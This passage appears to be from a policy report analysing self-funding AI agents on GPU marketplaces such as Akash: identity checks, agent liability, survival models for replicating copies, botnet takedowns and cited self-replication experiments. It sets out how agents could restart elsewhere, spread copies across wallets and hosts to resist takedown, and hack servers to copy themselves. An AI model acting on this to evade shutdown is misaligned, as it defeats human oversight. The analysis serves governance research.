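One objection to universal checks is privacy. A renter on Akash might have to give a name, a home address and perhaps a passport to a stranger with a gaming PC, who may not be able to store them safely. A journalist working on leaked documents could have good reason to avoid that. The usual answer is for the marketplace or a specialist company to check each renter once and tell the provider only that the renter has passed. BIS has asked for comments on such methods. However, any company that did the checks would hold a large collection of identity records that hackers could steal.

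Checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. The 2024 proposal allowed for verification without documents and for ways to help legitimate customers who failed a check. That would help some people, but a provider worried about penalties may find it easier to refuse such customers.

The cost of identity checks would fall hardest on small providers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from an association whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, objected to the proposal partly because it would harm providers. The average Akash lease is worth less than $6, so a $1 identity check would take more than a sixth of the provider's revenue if the renter never came back. BIS responded by letting each provider match its checks to its risks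 and by offering exemptions to those with good security practices. Sharing one check among providers would also be much cheaper than having each provider run its own.

Renters might also move to sellers in other countries. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India when CERT-In's rules were about to apply to them. An American provider on Akash that had to ask for a renter's name would compete for the same order with foreign providers that didn't have to. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University addressed this problem in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, which supported the customer checks as an important step despite their limitations but advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allied countries adopted complementary rules.

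Some critics doubted that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed with the proposal's aim but argued that its flaws would make it ineffective. Some companies had given BIS a similar warning in 2021, saying that serious hackers were clever enough to avoid identity checks.

This last objection applies strongly to criminals but less so to ordinary developers, many of whom would probably give their names if a seller asked. Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce the number of agents whose developers obey the law, but not to eliminate anonymous ones.

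### Making the agent itself liable

If sellers can't reliably identify the person behind an agent, the law could put some duties on the agent. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a corporation's, which wouldn't require any human-like rights. A victim could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims.

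Their reasons are practical. An agent that copies and modifies itself for years may behave very differently from the program its developer wrote. That makes it hard to trace a harmful act to a particular person, and a court needs a defendant that still exists and has money.

Qu and colleagues also warn that full personhood for agents could become a liability shield. Suppose an agent defrauds its customers of $20,000 and passes $19,000 of this to its developer. If only the agent were liable, the customers could recover just the $1,000 left in its wallet, and the developer would keep the rest. Qu and colleagues therefore want the law to reach both the agent's assets and the people who materially enable it or benefit from it. The developer would then be liable for the $19,000, but the customers could recover it only if someone could find the developer.

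They leave open whether a provider that rents a GPU to the agent "materially enables" it. If it does, providers would have a strong reason to check their customers, since one bad renter could cost them far more than the rent they earn. They might also refuse to rent to any customer they recognized as an agent. If it doesn't, people harmed by an anonymous developer's agent would have to rely on whatever was left in the agent's wallet for compensation.

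A bond could help those victims without anyone identifying the developer. An agent could lock $10,000 in a smart contract, and a provider's software could check that the money was there before bidding on the agent's order. Somebody would still have to decide which claims to pay. The law would also have to make providers require a bond, which raises the same questions about who the seller is.

Few agents could afford to lock away $10,000, however. An agent that struggles to earn $735 a month would need a sponsor or an insurer to put up the money, and an insurer would almost certainly want to know who had built the agent before covering it.

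## If one host shuts an agent down, can it start again elsewhere?

An agent can start again on another machine if copies of its code, memory and wallet key survive, it has money, and a program still running somewhere can rent the new machine. A marketplace supplies the machine but hardly any of the rest. An agent with several copies is harder to stop, but a small group of copies can easily die out by chance, even if new ones usually appear faster than anyone removes them.

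### What a restart needs

Suppose an agent's only copy runs in a container on Akash and the provider closes the lease.

| What the agent needs | Does Akash supply it? |
|---|---|
| Its code | No, but the public registry that stores the image probably still has it |
| Its memory and wallet key | No, because the storage that comes with a lease ends with the lease |
| Money | No, though the unspent deposit stays in escrow |
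| A willing seller | Yes, if another provider bids |
| Something running that can place the order | No, because the chain pauses the job and waits for the renter |

io.net and Dispersed can also supply another machine, but only to somebody with a working account.

To start again elsewhere, the agent needs a second copy or a small helper program on another server to order new compute, and that server's owner can also switch it off. A person could place the order instead, but the agent would then depend on someone the police may be able to find.

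An agent can restart quickly if everything is in place. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, which a machine can download in eight minutes at one gigabit per second. Finding a seller may take longer, as it did for the reviewers who waited hours for a bid on Akash.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a piece of speculative design, describes a hypothetical agent that carries out a dead person's wishes forever. Its money, its identity and a tamper-proof record of its memory are on a blockchain, so they outlast any server. Hu and Long conclude that no custodian could stop the agent, because anyone can buy computing power without an account. As with Hu and Fangting's agents, each server's owner could still stop the copy running on it, but the agent would lose only that machine. The blockchain record would prove that a backup of the agent's memory was genuine, but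 it couldn't replace a lost backup.

Hu and Long's agent spends only the income from its endowment. At a return of 4% a year, it would need an endowment of about $220,000 to cover the $735-a-month budget, or $327,000 to rent its own A100.

### Copying faster than hosts can remove

Qu and colleagues treat the survival of an agent with copies as a race. They expect its line to persist when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

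Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies get a machine and start working, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, police or anyone else remove working copies.

This condition compares averages and ignores chance, which a birth-death model, used by biologists for small populations, takes into account. The model assumes that each copy starts new ones at a constant rate and faces a constant risk of removal, independently of the others. Nobody has measured these rates for real agents. In this illustration, each copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies a week and has a removal rate of 0.4 a week. On average, a copy then lasts 2.5 weeks and starts 1.25 others.

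This agent comfortably meets Qu and colleagues' condition. If it begins with three copies, the expected number after a year is about 540, but there is a 51% chance that it will eventually have none.

To see why, let q be the chance that the line descended from one copy dies out. The first thing that happens to this copy is either its removal, with probability 0.4/0.9, or the start of a new copy, with probability 0.5/0.9. Removal ends the line. A new copy makes two lines, which both die out with probability q². Therefore:

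q = 0.4/0.9 + (0.5/0.9) × q²

The chance that one copy's line dies out is q = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. An agent that starts with three copies disappears only if all three lines die out, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%.

Although the expected number of copies after a year is 540, about half of such agents would have none left, and the rest would average about 1,100 each.

An agent that starts with three copies has a 37% chance of dying out in the first ten weeks, and most of its risk comes in this early period. If it starts with ten copies, its chance of ever dying out falls to 11%, and with 20 it is about 1%. An agent is therefore easiest to eliminate while it is small, but that is also when people are least likely to have noticed it.

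### Adding a spending limit and a shock

In the model, the number of copies can grow forever, but real copies have to pay rent and may compete for the same customers. The table assumes that each copy costs $735 a month and that the agent has a fixed spending limit. It uses the same illustrative rates as before and again starts with three copies.

| Monthly spending limit | Most copies at once | Average time until none are left |
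|---|---|---|
| $3,675 | 5 | 14 weeks |
| $7,350 | 10 | 33 weeks |
| $14,700 | 20 | 146 weeks |

With any limit on the number of copies, the agent is certain to die out eventually, because a run of bad luck will remove every copy. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 makes the agent last more than four times as long on average, so a loose limit may make little practical difference for years.

A limit on total spending would be stricter than a monthly one. If ten copies could spend only $10,000 altogether, they would run out of money in about six weeks. But somebody outside the agent has to enforce the limit, for example by controlling the wallet, because an agent that can rewrite its own code may remove a limit written there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this kind of replication is at the edge of what the organizations that deploy agents can govern, and warns that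 no party can enforce a shutdown once the copies are loose in an open environment.

Removals are also independent of each other in the model, but in practice one decision can remove many copies at once. If an agent with no spending limit has grown to 20 copies and one decision removes 18 of them, its chance of dying out rises from about 1% to 64%, even though the rates of copying and removal haven't changed.

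At these rates, the agent needs about 23 weeks of average growth to recover from losing 90% of its copies. If shocks of this size come more often than once every 23 weeks, the agent will eventually die out, even though it meets Qu and colleagues' condition in every week between shocks.

Several copies of an agent could plausibly go down at once on Akash, where two or three companies may own most of the GPUs that renters use. Copies that share a wallet can also lose their money at the same time if it is frozen, and copies that share an account with a model company can all lose access to inference at once. An agent can reduce this risk by giving each copy its own wallet and host, but each copy then needs its own savings.

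### What a public ledger of leases reveals

Anyone who wants to remove an agent's copies must first find them. Akash's blockchain publicly records which wallet rented from which provider, how much hardware it ordered, at what price and for how long. The manifest goes directly to the provider, and the chain stores only its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Copies started from identical manifests have the same hash, so an investigator who finds one copy can search for others. However, even a tiny difference between two manifests gives them unrelated hashes.

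Investigators can also look at money and timing. ACT credits aren't transferable, so each wallet has to get its own, and wallets that received AKT from the same address may have the same owner. Another clue is a wallet ordering identical hardware minutes after a different wallet's lease closes.

None of these clues proves that one operator is behind several wallets. New wallets are free, and if their money comes from different places, the ledger may show no connection. Unrelated people can also look like one operator. For example, Akash's one-click service for starting agents probably produces many similar leases for different customers.

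Because such agents are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent held 20 of the 43,540 leases that renters opened on Akash in the first quarter of 2026, and that a detection program flagged 90% of the agent's leases and 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 of the agent's leases and about 435 innocent ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. At these rates, a provider that closed every flagged lease would mostly hurt honest customers.

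io.net and Dispersed don't publish a comparable list of who rents each machine, so no one sees the whole market. If an agent loses a lease on Akash and a copy starts on io.net an hour later, neither network's records will connect the two.

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated ordering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also suggests tools that recognize AI-written text, which might lead investigators to the machine that produced it, but warns that tracking rogue AIs could be "effectively impossible". It also recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms. Checks at work platforms could affect an agent even if its host never asked for a name, because the agent still needs somewhere to earn money.

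### How botnets and their hosts recovered

There is no public record of anyone trying to remove a self-funding agent from many hosts. The closest evidence comes from botnets and similar criminal services. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals usually control through a smaller number of servers.

| Target | Action | First effect | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, a US host for botnets, November 2008 | Two internet carriers disconnected it | Spam worldwide fell by about two thirds | Earlier level after about four months |
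| TrickBot, October 2020 | Microsoft and partners disabled 120 of 128 known servers | Severe but brief disruption | Active again within weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police in several countries took over its servers | Activity almost stopped | After about ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | The FBI and partners cut off 700,000 infected computers and seized $8.6 million in crypto | Activity almost stopped | Small campaigns within four months |
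| Lumma, password-stealing software, May 2025 | Microsoft and law enforcement seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains | Sharp fall | Near its earlier level within about two months |

TrickBot is the clearest example of the race that Qu and colleagues describe. Microsoft and its partners first disabled 62 of 69 servers. The operators set up 59 more within days, and Microsoft's side disabled all but one of those. Removal was faster than replacement during that period, but Microsoft couldn't keep up the effort indefinitely, and the few surviving servers and their operators were enough to rebuild. Computers infected with TrickBot later helped bring back Emotet.

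Even a few hours online can be enough for an operation to move elsewhere. A few days after McColo went offline, it briefly regained a connection through another carrier. The operators of Rustock, one of its largest botnets, used those hours to direct their infected computers to new servers in Russia. An agent could similarly use a day's notice on Akash to move to another host.

An agent that restarts elsewhere under a new name could have trouble finding its customers again, and it has to pay rent in the meantime. Websites that sold attacks for knocking other sites offline had this problem after police began seizing dozens of them in December 2022. A study led by Cambridge researchers found that about half of the first group seized soon came back under new addresses, but that the returning sites had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors.

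Governments have also imposed sanctions on hosting companies that tolerate abuse. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs, and Dutch police seized 127 servers. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, that July. In November, the Treasury sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, which it said Aeza had used to move its network addresses out of reach of the sanctions. Stark Industries, a host that the EU sanctioned in May 2025, apparently learned of the plan in advance and moved much of its business to a new brand. There are no good public figures for how much abuse fell after these sanctions, but the sanctions didn't stop Aeza or Stark Industries from operating.

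A botnet runs on stolen computers and pays no rent, so losing income doesn't switch it off, whereas a self-funding agent on Akash stops when its escrow is empty. Botnets also came back because people rebuilt them, often people the police hadn't arrested. An agent with nobody behind it would have to do that work itself.

Police could disrupt centrally controlled botnets by seizing the servers that gave the orders. Each copy of an agent can make its own decisions, so there may be no such server to seize. But a botnet host like McColo protected its customers, whereas an ordinary Akash provider has little reason to protect an agent after a complaint.

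### METR's analysis and the case for refusal

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed how agents might spread outside human control. In its scenario, they would earn money, acquire computing power and hide from the authorities. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy gaming GPUs in shops. They could then spread their hardware over many hidden sites. If they used known anonymity methods competently, the authorities would probably not find most of the sites.

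METR found no decisive barrier to this, but it was unsure whether such agents would be an important threat. Its argument assumes that the agents are very capable and good at crime and keeping secrets, and that GPUs remain easy to buy.

Agents with $100 million a year to spend wouldn't fit on Akash. That would pay for about 7,600 A100s at Akash's average price, but the network's live page lists 452 GPUs of all kinds. A marketplace that small could at most help a group of agents survive its early stages, when the group is small enough to die out by chance.

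Qu and colleagues also doubt that central control can eliminate self-sovereign agents. Agents can spread across providers and countries and pay from their own wallets, so control by clouds, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". This assumes that some seller will always rent to these agents. The sanctioned hosts suggest this is realistic, since even governments acting together haven't eliminated hosting for criminals.

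Other AI safety researchers think that a few coordinated refusals would be enough in practice. Agents have to deal with people to earn money, and they become easier to notice as they earn and spend more. They would also have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. On this view, a government that was seriously worried could cut off most of their money and hardware. This assumes that the important companies would cooperate and could recognize an agent. The second assumption is weaker because a wallet or lease reveals so little.

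The number of hosts that would have to refuse an agent to stop it from restarting depends on the hardware it needs. Two or three datacenter owners could shut an agent that needs a large GPU out of most of the suitable machines on Akash. An agent that runs on a $5 server would be much harder to shut out, because it has thousands of possible hosts around the world. It would be more vulnerable to refusal by companies that sell inference for crypto, because there are fewer of them.

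The two sides are also partly talking about different things: whether any one agent survives, and whether such agents continue to exist. Suppose people launch one new agent a month, each with three copies and a spending limit that allows ten copies. At the illustrative rates, each agent lasts 33 weeks on average, so about eight would be running at any time, even though each one eventually dies out. Qu and colleagues would be right that such agents continue to exist. But stricter hosts could still shorten each agent's life, which would reduce both the number running and the harm they do. Preventing new launches would require finding the people behind them.

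Qu and colleagues reply that even rare agents can matter, as early malware and botnets did. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that some agents could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, but that a catastrophically dangerous one could be "extraordinarily difficult" to shut down. Allen and colleagues include unstoppable agents among the possible dangers of combining AI with crypto, but leave open which of those dangers are realistic.

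### Later experiments

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that researchers had so far shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. It listed cloud companies' identity checks among the steps where models failed. Akash's wallet-only route avoids those checks.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had shown by May that a model could spread through a chain of machines without human help after the first instruction. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, is open-weight and can run on a single A100. It broke into a server, installed a working copy of itself and gave that copy the same instruction. The chain reached three new machines, in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In separate tests of a single step, the model produced a working copy in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

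That is hundreds of times faster than the 0.5 copies a week in the birth-death model, but the researchers had set up the target servers with simple weaknesses and no defenses, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The experiment shows that copying itself needn't be slow, but not how long copies would last on the open internet or whether they could pay for themselves.

If a population of agents got out of control, governments could do more than rely on individual sellers to refuse them service. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a graduated response, from isolating particular systems to cutting off computing and networks and, in the worst case, shutting down power. The AI could survive at first if it was contained, but the authorities would have to eliminate it before lifting the restrictions, since dormant copies might start again. The harsher measures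 would themselves do enormous damage, so they make sense only in a catastrophe. An agent that sends spam from a few rented servers would justify little more than isolating those servers.

Some future agents may not need to rent compute at all. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such copies to double only every few days, but they think it would be hard to shut down because it has no central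 point. It would use other people's devices without paying, so running out of money or being refused by a marketplace would not stop it.
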